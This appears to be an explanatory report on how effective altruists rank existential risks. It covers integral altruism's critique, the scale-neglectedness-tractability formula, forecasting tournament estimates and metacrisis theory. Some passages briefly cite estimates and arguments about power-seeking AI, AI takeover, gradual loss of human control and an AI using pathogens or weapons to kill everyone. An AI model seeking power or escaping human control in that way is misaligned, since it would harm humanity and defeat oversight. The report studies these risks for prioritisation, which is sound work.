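# Rationality-centred and broader worldviews in the prioritisation of existential risks

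## What is the debate about, and who takes part in it?

Effective altruism is a movement and a set of ideas about how to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. The organisers of an *EA Summit* in Wellington, New Zealand, in September 2026 invited people interested in "using reason and evidence to find the most effective ways to help others". One root of the movement is a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it ruins good clothes, and Singer argued that the duty is no weaker when the child is on another continent. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) notes that Leif Wenar, a philosopher hostile to effective altruism, has called this "the most famous argument in modern philosophy".

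Effective altruists first applied the argument to global poverty, where they could compare charities by the good each does per dollar. Many later turned to existential risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential, so a collapse with survivors can count if humanity never recovers. Michael Dickens (2015), in *On values spreading*, used the narrower term "extinction risk" in a similarly broad way, to include any event that collapses civilization so far that very good futures can no longer be achieved. Misaligned AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war are the usual candidates.

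Cause prioritisation means deciding which of these problems should get the next unit of money or work. The main tool for it is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one grant will certainly save 50 lives, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people. The second grant has an expected value of 1,000 lives, twenty times that of the first, although it will achieve nothing 999 times out of 1,000. The ranking also depends on a probability that nobody can observe. If the true chance is below one in 20,000, the first grant has the higher expected value.

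In this report, a "rationality-centred approach" means ranking problems by explicit argument, probability estimates and expected value. Effective altruists usually do this with a formula that combines a problem's scale, neglectedness and tractability. A "broader worldview" also draws on systems thinking (explaining events by the interactions and feedback among parts of a larger whole), psychology, culture and informal judgement. The debate is about whether and how the broader worldview should change the ranking.

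### Decoupling

Much of the disagreement is about decoupling, the habit of analysing a problem in isolation from its social and cultural context.

AI alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, is a good example. A researcher who decouples it asks which training methods and tests would make a system reliable. The question is clear, and people can make progress on it without any opinion about company finance or relations between states. But it leaves out who will use the answer, and under what pressure. Several companies are racing to build AI. If a reliable training method takes an extra six months, a company that adopts it may fall behind a competitor that does not, so a method that works in the laboratory can still go unused. Someone who considers this context will treat the race as part of the problem, and may prefer a rule that binds every company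 over a better training method. The same person may also worry that safety-minded people who start their own AI company add another competitor to the race.

Critics complain that effective altruists separate a problem from its context, which is known as decoupling, and then forget to bring the context back in. Hardly anyone in the debate objects to decoupling itself, since most science depends on it.

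### Four positions

People in the debate seldom label themselves, and several of them straddle two camps, but their views fall into four groups.

Some would keep the rationality-centred approach as it is. *Consider which direction of change would be an improvement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (the movement's main discussion site), argues that attempts to quantify value are "highly fallible", but that with good judgement they beat "pure vibes". On this view, a numerical estimate is a best guess in a form that other people can check, not a claim to certainty. Dickens also supports this approach, and wrote in a 2026 comment that cost-effectiveness is precisely why he works on AI safety. He concedes that nobody can give a precise figure for such work, but thinks it is easy to show that its impact is orders of magnitude above that of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor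 households. He adds the large proviso that much AI safety work close to effective altruism has turned out to do net harm.

Others would include systemic considerations in the existing calculation. For example, a training method might cut the risk from AI by a tenth if every company used it. An analyst who puts the chance of universal adoption at 30 per cent, because companies are racing each other, should then estimate a 3 per cent cut (ignoring any benefit from partial adoption). A forum commenter named Elliot took this view in 2026, calling the claim that there are real drawbacks to looking at existential risks in isolation "big and important if true" and saying that its advocates could comfortably argue for it within the norms of effective altruism. Another commenter, Tandena Wagner, would let systems thinkers find root problems and neglected frames and then hand these over to "EA-style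 problem-solving".

A third camp wants to use other ways of judging alongside the calculation. Unlike absorption, this approach keeps some judgements out of the estimate. People may use an intuition, a moral rule or a sense of the wider situation to choose which question to ask, or to overrule the answer. Integral altruism, a group that has organised since 2025, is the clearest case. In *Wise Altruism*, JonahW also looks for a way of doing good under radical uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible outcomes and so probabilities have no firm basis. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew comes close to this camp while defending effective altruism against Wenar. Crooked Timber reads his defence as rehabilitating effective altruism as "an imperfect and wiser tool", more attentive to practical and local knowledge.

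The last option, which few people fully support, is to replace the approach altogether. Alexander Herwix, a forum commenter, leans towards this view. He argues that "traditional" effective altruism takes a stable Earth system for granted and looks only for marginal improvements, holding everything else equal. He cites Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions and speaks of the starting point for a new "paradigm", but the first practical changes he expects are modest: more recognition of systemic perspectives in the movement's discussions and more openness to the value of ecosystems. A reader of JonahW went further and welcomed a shift from ethics as calculation to ethics as "a practice of wisdom".

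Even strong critics of the rationality-centred approach tend to keep some of its methods. A commenter who signs as Stavros told effective altruists that most of their projects were like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Asked how long civilisation has, he gave 50 per cent odds of irreversible loss within 30 years and 80 per cent within 50, and he recommended working on the survival of civilisation as the only option with positive expected value. He disputes what should go into the calculation but still uses it.

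### From a forum question to an organised group

Through the 2010s, philosophers argued that effective altruism's search for measurable gains in welfare would sideline institutional reform, which is slower, harder and often more expensive. In 2022 critics turned to the movement's culture, arguing that the people who rank risks share a worldview that distorts their ranking. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and his later conviction for fraud brought existing criticisms to a new audience.

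Around the start of 2023, a member of the forum asked in *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective* why effective altruists said so little about the metacrisis. The term refers to the claim that the major global risks share structural, cultural and psychological roots. This member had been following Daniel Schmachtenberger, a popular speaker on the subject, and the Consilience Project, which publishes essays on it, and was surprised to find almost no discussion of either on a site so focused on existential risk.

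The answers are typical of how the two sides talk past each other. One respondent thought the questioner might well be the first to look into it, and added that the concept seemed "pretty sus". Stavros attributed the distance to temperament, saying that people who study the metacrisis are pessimists, effective altruists are optimists, and each group dismisses the other. Another commenter sympathised with the concern about collective action but wanted clear pairs of problems and solutions, with good evidence, a simple mechanism and enough feedback to tell whether the solution works. For this commenter, switching to approval voting (in which voters may back as many candidates as they like) met that standard, but questioning "the very idea of 'the economy'" did not.

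Also in 2023, contributors to a volume of critical essays contrasted the movement's impartiality, its refusal to favour some people over others, with a feminist ethics of care. The arguments of these years came mostly from outside the movement or from individuals on its forum, but in 2025 sympathetic insiders began to organise.

Euan McLean, who describes himself as an "ex particle physicist and AI safety guy", runs Integral Altruism, which by its own account began in January 2025. He had spent seven years in effective altruism while also attending gatherings of what its members call the liminal or metamodern scene, a loose network of people interested in wisdom practices, systems thinking and the metacrisis. He chose the metacrisis as the theme of the group's first meetup, *int/a meetup #1*, and 17 people came. The group held its first residential summit in Kent in July 2025 and a second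 in December.

By March 2026, when it appealed for funds, Integral Altruism had about 300 people in its online community, and roughly 150 had attended an event in London. Eighty people had applied for the 32 places at its two summits. Everyone involved was a volunteer, and the appeal was mainly meant to pay McLean a salary for a year. He works with five other "core stewards", Patrick Gruban, Christine Tan, Tildy Stokes, Toby Jolly and Finn Clancy. Gruban is acting chief executive of Successif and Tan is executive director of Effective Thesis, so at least some of the group's leaders hold senior posts in the movement it wants to reform.

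### What integral altruists want

A workshop at the summer summit produced five principles. The group has published them in its newsletter, and by 1 April 2026 they were also on the forum, in McLean's (2026) post *What is integral altruism?* The central claim is that effective altruism's toolkit is "powerful but incomplete".

McLean's post opens with criticisms of effective altruism. It says that effective altruists focus on a narrow range of causes, especially AI safety, despite radical uncertainty, and that they distrust any tool outside formal rationality, such as intuition. It also says that the movement gives too little weight to systemic change and that a bias towards action may have done damage, with the AI race and FTX as possible examples. Finally, some members make sacrifices that end in burnout, and unacknowledged motives such as seeking status, power or relief from guilt may be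 clouding the movement's collective judgement.

McLean's remedy for all six is "more wisdom". He takes his definition from the psychologist Igor Grossmann: recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, being aware of context, taking other perspectives, and carefully balancing different viewpoints and interests. Each of the five principles pairs something that effective altruists already do with something the group thinks they lack.

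| Principle | Kept from effective altruism | Added | Example in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Spectrum Knowing | Rigorous explicit reasoning | Intuition and knowledge from experience, with a sense of when to use each | Mindfulness or journaling as part of making a decision |
| Moving at the Speed of Wisdom | Energy for action | Judgement about when to wait; collective action over individual heroism | Consulting stakeholders before a high-impact action; not founding AI companies in order to race to the front |
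| Decoupling & Recoupling | Isolating the most important problems | Attention to the larger system and one's own place in it | Treating systemic and cultural change as causes in their own right |
| Practicing Fractal Altruism | Ambition to have the largest positive impact | Friendship, family, beauty and the sacred as ends in themselves | Career advice that also considers the worker's own life |
| Inner Work, Outer Change | Support for intellectual and career growth | Psychological and spiritual growth | Meditation that strengthens the wish to help others |

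The third principle matters most for existential risk. McLean writes that the risks are highly interconnected, and that decoupling helps people make progress on each one but can also blind them to the connections. He wants both kinds of frame to be available.

Integral Altruism's stated aim is to complement effective altruism. McLean hopes for a "symbiotic" relationship, says that the group does not want to draw people away from high-impact work, and points out that many members hold conventional effective altruist jobs. The group's home page is more critical. It shares the goal of doing the most good but wants to "break free" from assumptions of the current movement, among them classical utilitarianism and "naive rationalism". Someone who drops those assumptions loses much of the reason for ranking by expected value. A commenter named Tobias could not tell whether integral altruism was a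 different way of doing effective altruism or a competing worldview. McLean answered that the group had discussed the question at length without finding a clear answer, and that the difference might lie in what each side emphasises in practice.

### Objections and replies

Most of the public response is in the comments under *What is integral altruism?*, which show what worries engaged readers but not how many people share those worries.

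Dickens objected most bluntly, arguing that the post advocates things that are "difficult to disagree with", such as wisdom and full-spectrum knowing, without acknowledging trade-offs or offering anything concrete about how effective altruists could do more good. McLean pointed Dickens to his statement in the post that he meant to describe the principles, not argue for them, and hoped to make them more concrete later. He added that making a full case would be a big project because the two communities start from such different assumptions.

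The charge about trade-offs is slightly too strong. In a footnote, McLean acknowledges that "zoomed out" frames such as the metacrisis may show more of the system but be less tractable, meaning that extra effort produces less progress. The principle on fractal altruism also includes honesty about trade-offs between personal, community and global goods. But the post doesn't explain how to settle these trade-offs, so a reader with a fixed budget learns that both frames have drawbacks but gets no help deciding which one to fund.

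Wagner made a related point in a separate exchange. The group's recommendations all widen the view, with more intuition, more frames and more openness, but at some stage people have to narrow it again, give up options and commit to something that may be wrong. Wagner granted that metrics are always flawed, but called this "the cost of actually acting in the world". McLean's reply to Wagner was the group's most considered answer. He wrote that integrating two approaches means having both at hand and applying whichever works better, because the best frame, tool or action depends on the person, the problem and much else. An individual project can still commit fully to one of them. He later added that "integrate" can also mean looking for an action that holds up whichever of the two views is correct.

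The reply answers the accusation that integral altruists never choose. It leaves open the harder question of how to recognise the contexts, and until someone answers that, "use what works best in your context" is difficult to disagree with. Wagner, who was otherwise persuaded by much of the reply, asked which features of a situation matter and when they make no difference.

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. A commenter named Richard urged the group to write down what it thinks the effective altruist worldview gets wrong, including the philosophical assumptions behind the practical mistakes. He suggested that Bankman-Fried may have shared most of the movement's stated principles but lacked the ordinary ethics it takes for granted. McLean agreed that more precision would be good but did not want a list of claims that members must believe. He thinks effective altruism began as the question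 of how to do the most good and became a fixed answer, a short list of careers, and he does not want the group to repeat that.

One sympathiser, speaking only personally, was asked for an intervention that the group would rate highly and effective altruists overlook. The sympathiser named arts charities, but said that the group more often rates an intervention lower than effective altruists do, and gave unconditional cash transfers as an example. Neither example concerns existential risk. The closest thing to evidence about existential risk is a testimonial in the Integral Altruism funding appeal by Ben R. Smith, who leads an AI governance taskforce at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Smith writes that the group moved him from "single-threat models" towards concern with cascading failures, failures of coordination and the gradual loss of human control. He writes as an insider, having helped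 to draft the five principles.

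## How does the rationality-centred approach rank existential risks?

Effective altruists rank risks by how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do on each. This ranking can differ a great deal from a ranking by size, because a huge risk may already be well funded, or nobody may know how to reduce it. The next dollar would then do more good on a smaller risk.

Nobody can directly measure the good the next dollar does, so analysts split it into factors that are easier to estimate. The standard account is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which dates mostly from 2017. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good, credits the original idea to Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

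The factors are scale, tractability (80,000 Hours says "solvability") and neglectedness. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes each of them as a ratio, in nearly these words:

- Scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

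An analyst then multiplies the three ratios. "% of the problem solved" is the denominator of the first and the numerator of the second, so it cancels, as does "% increase in resources" between the second and the third. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollar, the quantity the analyst wanted.

This cancellation follows from the definitions, so it is not evidence about the world. The case for the split is practical, because people can look up how much money a problem receives and can at least argue in an orderly way about how bad it is. Tractability is harder to estimate. An analyst who already knows what a project achieves and what it costs can divide one by the other and skip the formula, but for existential risks analysts usually don't know this and have to guess. 80,000 Hours concedes that tractability is typically the hardest factor to score and that, where a problem needs new techniques,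 the score is a judgement call, ideally backed by a survey of experts.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and that the world spends $1,000m a year on reducing it. Engineered pandemics carry a 3 per cent risk and receive $300m a year. In both fields, a 1 per cent rise in funding solves 0.1 per cent of the problem.

| | AI | Engineered pandemics | AI, if its funding had already doubled |
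|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Existing funding | $1,000m | $300m | $2,000m |
| Rise in funding from an extra $1m | 0.1% | 0.333% | 0.05% |
| Share of the problem solved | 0.01% | 0.0333% | 0.005% |
| Risk removed, in percentage points | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

An extra $1m removes the same amount of risk from either problem, although AI is more than three times as dangerous. If AI's existing funding doubles, the same $1m is a smaller proportional increase and removes half as much risk, so the pandemic dollar is now twice as good. (The table ignores the risk that the additional $1,000m would itself have removed, which would make the next AI dollar slightly worse still.)

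When two problems are equally tractable, their ranking depends only on risk divided by existing funding. This ratio is the same for AI (10 ÷ 1,000) and pandemics (3 ÷ 300). Tractability can also change the order. If biologists found a way to achieve twice as much with each proportional increase in funding, pandemics would rank above AI even at the original spending levels.

Because problems differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours converts each factor to a logarithmic score, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. It then adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors. Its tables give the AI example 16 for scale (eliminating a 10 per cent extinction risk), 4 for neglectedness ($1bn of annual spending) and 6 for tractability (solving about a tenth of the problem by doubling the effort), a total of 26. Pandemics score about 15, 5 and 6, which is also 26. Interpolation in the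 organisation's conversion table gives a cut in existential risk of about 0.0001 percentage points per extra worker for a total of 26. 80,000 Hours advises against putting weight on such absolute figures and uses the scores to compare problems.

### What the formula assumes

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. On this assumption, a dollar is half as useful when existing funding doubles. If a field instead needs a minimum size before it achieves anything, the first dollars are the least useful. 80,000 Hours allows that returns might increase at very small scales but thinks this is more likely within a single organisation than across a whole problem.

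Low funding is also an ambiguous sign, because other people may have overlooked the problem or may have decided that nothing could be done. *Against neglectedness*, another forum post, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The organisation itself says that neglectedness is a good proxy only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons. It offers one such reason for existential risk, which is that societies greatly undervalue future generations, so someone who does value them should find good opportunities that others have left.

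The analyst also has to decide whose effort counts. A company that trains its AI system to follow instructions because customers will pay for it does some safety work unintentionally. 80,000 Hours usually counts only deliberate effort under neglectedness, and lowers the tractability score where much of the useful work is happening anyway. Social context, such as the race between AI companies, can also lower the tractability score. Scale should ideally include the benefits that progress on one problem has for others. This matters most for risk factors, which are conditions, such as war between great powers, that raise the probability of several catastrophes. The formula can therefore account for most of the critics' complaints, but an analyst who leaves out the context will still get a score, and the calculation won't show that anything is missing.

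### Published estimates of the risks

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. In his personal judgement, the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 was about one in six, including 10 per cent from AI, 3.3 per cent from engineered pathogens and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war.

Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute tried to collect estimates more systematically. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-run questions. Participants first made their own forecasts, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their numbers. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. Because forecasts of extinction by 2100 could not be checked in time, the organisers scored the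 long-run questions by how well each participant predicted the others' forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 20 per cent among experts and 9 per cent among superforecasters.

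*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* records a later set of crowd forecasts as they stood on 24 September 2023. The table below lists all of these beside Ord's figures.

| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Tournament experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Crowd, September 2023: near extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 3.39% |
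| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1.01% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.06% |

The columns measure slightly different things. Ord's category is the broadest because it includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In the tournament, extinction meant a population below 5,000, while the crowd forecasts required a population fall of at least 95 per cent within 25 years. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk. Their figure for pathogens includes natural ones and comes from only seven people, surveyed after the tournament. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, explains that the organisers kept extinction by pathogens out of the team discussions because they feared participants would generate dangerous ideas.

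Estimates from outside the tournament vary more widely. The lowest estimate for AI that Rose Hadshar lists in her account of the AI results, also written with the institute, is 0.0005 per cent by 2120, and Ord's is 20,000 times as high.

### How much the disagreement changes the ranking

The rationality-centred approach changes the order less than one might expect. AI ranks first in every column of the table, whoever made the estimates, but the size of its lead varies. Ord and the tournament's experts think AI is about three times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. The superforecasters put it at 38 times as dangerous, even though they give AI a much lower absolute risk. If the two fields were equally tractable, a donor who trusted Ord would switch to pandemics once AI had more than about three times as much funding, while one who trusted the superforecasters would wait until it had 38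 times as much. The superforecasters' ratio is not very reliable, however, because they discussed AI for months but answered the question about pathogens in a survey, without discussion.

Nuclear war shows the reverse pattern. AI is 100 times as dangerous on Ord's figures and only about five times on those of the superforecasters. (Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on such ratios, but for AI and nuclear war they clearly do not.)

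The ranking depends more on which outcome is considered than on who makes the forecast. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and AI a 2.13 per cent chance, which reverses their order for extinction. Two people can therefore accept the same forecasts but rank the risks differently if one cares mainly about the survival of the species and the other mainly about mass death in this century.

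The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an additional $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50bn in a world that was spending nothing on catastrophic risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave more of the $50bn to nuclear war. Her explanation is that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought it deserved less money overall than nuclear war. The same reasoning applies in the worked example, where existing funding can outweigh the size of the risk.

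### Why experts and superforecasters differ

Part of the gap comes from disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive at all. Sceptics in the tournament doubted that making models larger would keep producing progress, and cited a long record of failed predictions. But a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI which can fully substitute for human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. Those who were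 more worried replied that an AI system could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once.

The experts' medians are poor evidence of what specialists in general believe, because of how the experts were recruited and how many dropped out. The organisers recruited some of them through the Effective Altruism Forum and through organisations that work on existential risk. According to the full report, as quoted by a reader in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42 per cent of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Another commenter notes that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

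Few participants changed their minds after four months of paid argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if participants were sifting the evidence methodically, but less puzzling if they were trying to confirm what they already thought. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

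The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so it does not settle which group to trust on those risks.

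This surprise about AI ought to raise the superforecasters' estimate somewhat, but their own answers suggest a limit to the increase. When they assumed that general AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate rose about fourfold, which widens AI's lead in their ranking but still leaves them well below the experts. All the risk estimates in the table date from 2023 or earlier, so none of them reflects the surprise.

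A more basic worry is whether such small probabilities mean anything. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject before and were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

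A distortion that affects every risk equally does not change the ranking. If a forecaster's numbers are all ten times too high, the ratios between them stay the same. The errors may be partly of this kind, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. But a uniform error does matter when someone compares existential risks with malaria or factory farming, whose scale does not depend on such forecasts. The published forecasts are therefore better evidence for how to divide money among existential risks than for how much to spend on them in total.

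### The premises behind putting AI first

A commenter in the forum discussion of integral altruism, who accepts that supporting AI safety can be reasonable but thinks the movement has gone much too far in that direction, drew up a list of what its supporters have to assume. According to this commenter, someone who thinks they should focus on AI safety needs to believe roughly all of the following:

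- Advanced AI will arrive soon.
- More intelligent systems do not tend to become more moral, or the tendency is too weak to prevent a disaster.
- Other global catastrophes are a long way off. Failing that, they must hardly matter to humanity's long-term prospects, and future people must count as much as present ones.
- A flourishing human future has positive expected value.
- Raising the chance of a flourishing future does more good than improving average welfare within it.
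- People in AI safety have learned from their mistakes, and their work will reliably do more good than harm.
- The public will not take up AI safety so strongly that extra work achieves little.
- The person in question has a greater comparative advantage in AI safety than in any other cause.

The commenter adds that there are surely other premises, and that anyone who promotes AI safety as the movement's main cause must believe the last one listed is true of most of the audience.

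When one of the eight premises for ranking AI first fails, AI safety usually becomes less valuable without becoming worthless, and AI comes second only if the loss exceeds its lead. AI can therefore still rank first even if some premises are false. All eight would hold only 17 per cent of the time if each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, but multiplying like this is right when every step has to happen for an event to occur. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated the risk from power-seeking AI this way. Hadshar gives his figures as 65 per cent that the relevant kind of system becomes feasible by 2070, 80 per cent that there are strong incentives to build it, 40 per cent that safe versions are much harder to make, and 65 per cent that some systems then seek power and do enormous damage, which multiply to about 14 per cent.

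Someone who gives even odds that intelligence would bring enough morality with it to prevent disaster should halve Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI to 5, assuming that he had not already allowed for the possibility. That is still one and a half times his figure for engineered pathogens. A lower chance of advanced AI this century also reduces the risk in proportion, but the superforecasters, though sceptical about its arrival, still gave AI the largest share of the marginal money. Public interest in AI safety makes the cause less neglected, but it would have to bring in a great deal of money or labour before another cause overtook AI. How much depends on the size of AI's initial lead.

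The premise about other catastrophes is stronger than the argument needs. Pandemics can be both a near-term risk and important to the long-term future, and AI will still come first if an extra dollar spent on it removes more risk. *Longtermists should work on AI*, a forum post whose author is more than 75 per cent confident in its claim, seems right to treat the size of the biological risk as the main question for the argument.

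Valuing future people equally with present ones isn't strictly required either. A 0.38 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of about 30 million lives, even without counting future generations. Leaving them out does remove most of the difference between killing everyone and killing a tenth of humanity, which strengthens the case for prioritising nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures.

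If the human future has negative expected value, preventing extinction may do harm in the long run, whether the threat is AI or a pandemic. The premise that the future has positive expected value therefore supports work on existential risk in general, but does little to show which risk should come first. The commenter does see a tension between this premise and the one about morality, finding it hard to believe both that greater intelligence brings no moral improvement and that a stable and desirable long-term future is available. If they do conflict, nobody can adjust one without reconsidering the other. Someone who denies that a higher chance of survival matters more than a better future could also still prioritise AI, since AI may do a lot to determine what the future is like, but would favour different work on it.

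AI safety work must also do more good than harm on average, because otherwise it would increase risk. It need not do good reliably, since a project that might backfire can still have positive expected value. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of removing 0.002 percentage points of risk and a 40 per cent chance of adding 0.001. On average it removes 0.0008 percentage points. But if the possible harm is 0.003, the average is zero, and if the harm is any greater, the project should not go ahead, however large the risk from AI may be. Even Dickens concedes that much of the work close to effective altruism has done harm. Defenders therefore most need to establish that AI safety work does net good, and a high estimate of AI risk does not support that premise.

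Personal advantage can determine which career someone should choose without affecting where a donor should give. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median worker, which is more than enough to outweigh a threefold lead for AI. A movement could therefore rank AI first and, without contradicting itself, advise many of its members to work on something else. This makes the commenter's condition about the majority of the audience too strict, though it does apply to a movement that gives nearly everyone the same advice.

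### Did cost-effectiveness lead people to AI safety?

Dickens says this reasoning moved him, but another participant in the same thread thinks that calculating cost-effectiveness made it harder for effective altruists to turn to AI, and that intellectual openness helped them. On this account, global health and factory farming belong to one paradigm, where cost-effectiveness is useful, and AI safety belongs to another, where it mostly isn't. The participant also argues that AI safety is short of talented people more than of money, and that money cannot buy them. Funders struggle to identify good research even in hindsight, much of the difficulty lies in avoiding harm, and it is unclear how success should be measured.

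Dickens replies that only *rigorously measurable* cost-effectiveness counts against AI safety, and that his own comparison with cash transfers does not need a precise figure. His opponent answers that a communist could use much the same reasoning to show that a proletarian revolution beats cash transfers by orders of magnitude. In both cases, the opponent says, the worldview determines the conclusion and the talk of cost-effectiveness comes at the end. The commenter who listed the premises makes a related complaint that the movement used to promise "evidence and reason" in its slogan but has dropped the evidence by focusing on AI.

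The historical dispute is unresolved, because Dickens can speak only for his own motives and his opponent offers no record of how others decided. The comparison with revolution is still a good one, because it shows that a large ratio proves little when the person calculating it also supplied the probability. A fair test is whether different inputs would change the recommendation. Someone who would keep funding AI safety after its budget had grown a hundredfold, or after learning that most past projects did harm, is not relying on cost-effectiveness. The tournament participants pass a modest version of this test, since the superforecasters divided money differently when the question changed from an extra $10,000 to a new $50bn.

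### Where effort goes, and MacAskill's proposal to widen it

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, listed the movement's main causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biorisk and "meta" work, which includes building the movement. His list does not include nuclear war or climate change.

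AI safety has grown into a separate field. MacAskill reports that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. Fellowships such as MATS train a steady supply of AI safety researchers, and some employers offer starting packages of around $1m a year, including shares. Some people conclude that effective altruism has served its purpose and can fade away. Others want it to return to global health and animal welfare.

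MacAskill proposes that the movement should work to make the transition to a society with artificial general intelligence go well, including the parts that AI safety does not usually cover. His examples include the character and possible welfare of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy, the gradual loss of human control and the governance of space. He would keep the existing causes. About 15 per cent of people in the movement would work primarily on the new areas for now, rising to 30 per cent or more, and about half of its online public debate would be about the transition.

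MacAskill defends this in the familiar terms of scale and neglectedness. He thinks the AI problems outside technical alignment and biorisk are together at least as important as those two, and that hardly anyone is training people to work on them. He would rather see the next person enter one of these areas than join technical safety research. He even lists "high-decoupling" among the habits of mind the new work needs. Yet several of his causes concern institutions, public reasoning and the distribution of power, which critics accuse effective altruists of ignoring. He reaches these causes using the same method. His argument also meets the test above, because the growth of AI safety is part of why he would send the next person elsewhere.

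The new areas are weakest on tractability, as MacAskill acknowledges. They have few organisations to join and could not yet absorb many people, so he expects most of those interested to do other work first and move across later. He compares these areas to AI takeover and biorisk around 2014. He also accepts that his case will look weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover very likely, since reducing that risk would then matter more than almost anything else. However, he has found that some people with much higher estimates than his own agree with him to some degree.

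Dividing AI into many smaller causes creates a further difficulty because, as 80,000 Hours warns, narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. It also warns that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. In the worked example, suppose that AI-enabled coups account for one of AI's ten percentage points of risk and receive $20m of its $1,000m. With the same tractability as before, an extra $1m raises funding by 5 per cent, solves 0.5 per cent of the problem and removes 0.005 percentage points of risk, five times as much as it would in AI as a whole. An analyst who combined the $20m with AI's full ten percentage points of risk would get 0.05 percentage points, ten times too high.

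## Do existential risks share a root cause?

MacAskill splits AI into smaller problems and ranks each one. Metacrisis theorists instead treat AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and ecological collapse as symptoms of a single problem. If they are right, ranking these risks separately means comparing symptoms, and work on their shared cause might reduce all of them at once.

The best-known version of the theory comes from Daniel Schmachtenberger, a co-founder of the Consilience Project, whose *About the Project* presents the metacrisis as "a unified theory for making sense of the world". Broadly, the theory is that technology keeps getting more powerful, anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, and institutions and culture don't keep up.

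### Rivalry multiplied by technology

Schmachtenberger calls the underlying causes "generator functions". Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a short statement of the theory, traces every human-made existential risk to two of them. The first is rivalry multiplied by technology. People, companies and states try to win at the expense of others or of shared resources, using ever more powerful tools. The second is fragility, which arises because built systems cannot repair themselves and wear down the living systems they depend on until both are easy to break. An irrigation network that drains its own aquifer would be an example. According to the statement, any civilisation that leaves both causes in place "will inexorably self-terminate".

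In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 7*), Schmachtenberger explains the danger of rivalry by comparing humans with other predators. Lions and gazelles mutate at about the same rate, so when lions get faster, gazelles do too, and neither wipes out the other. If lions suddenly became a thousand times faster, they would eat all the gazelles and then starve. Humans pose a similar danger because they invent tools far faster than their prey, forests or rivals can adapt.

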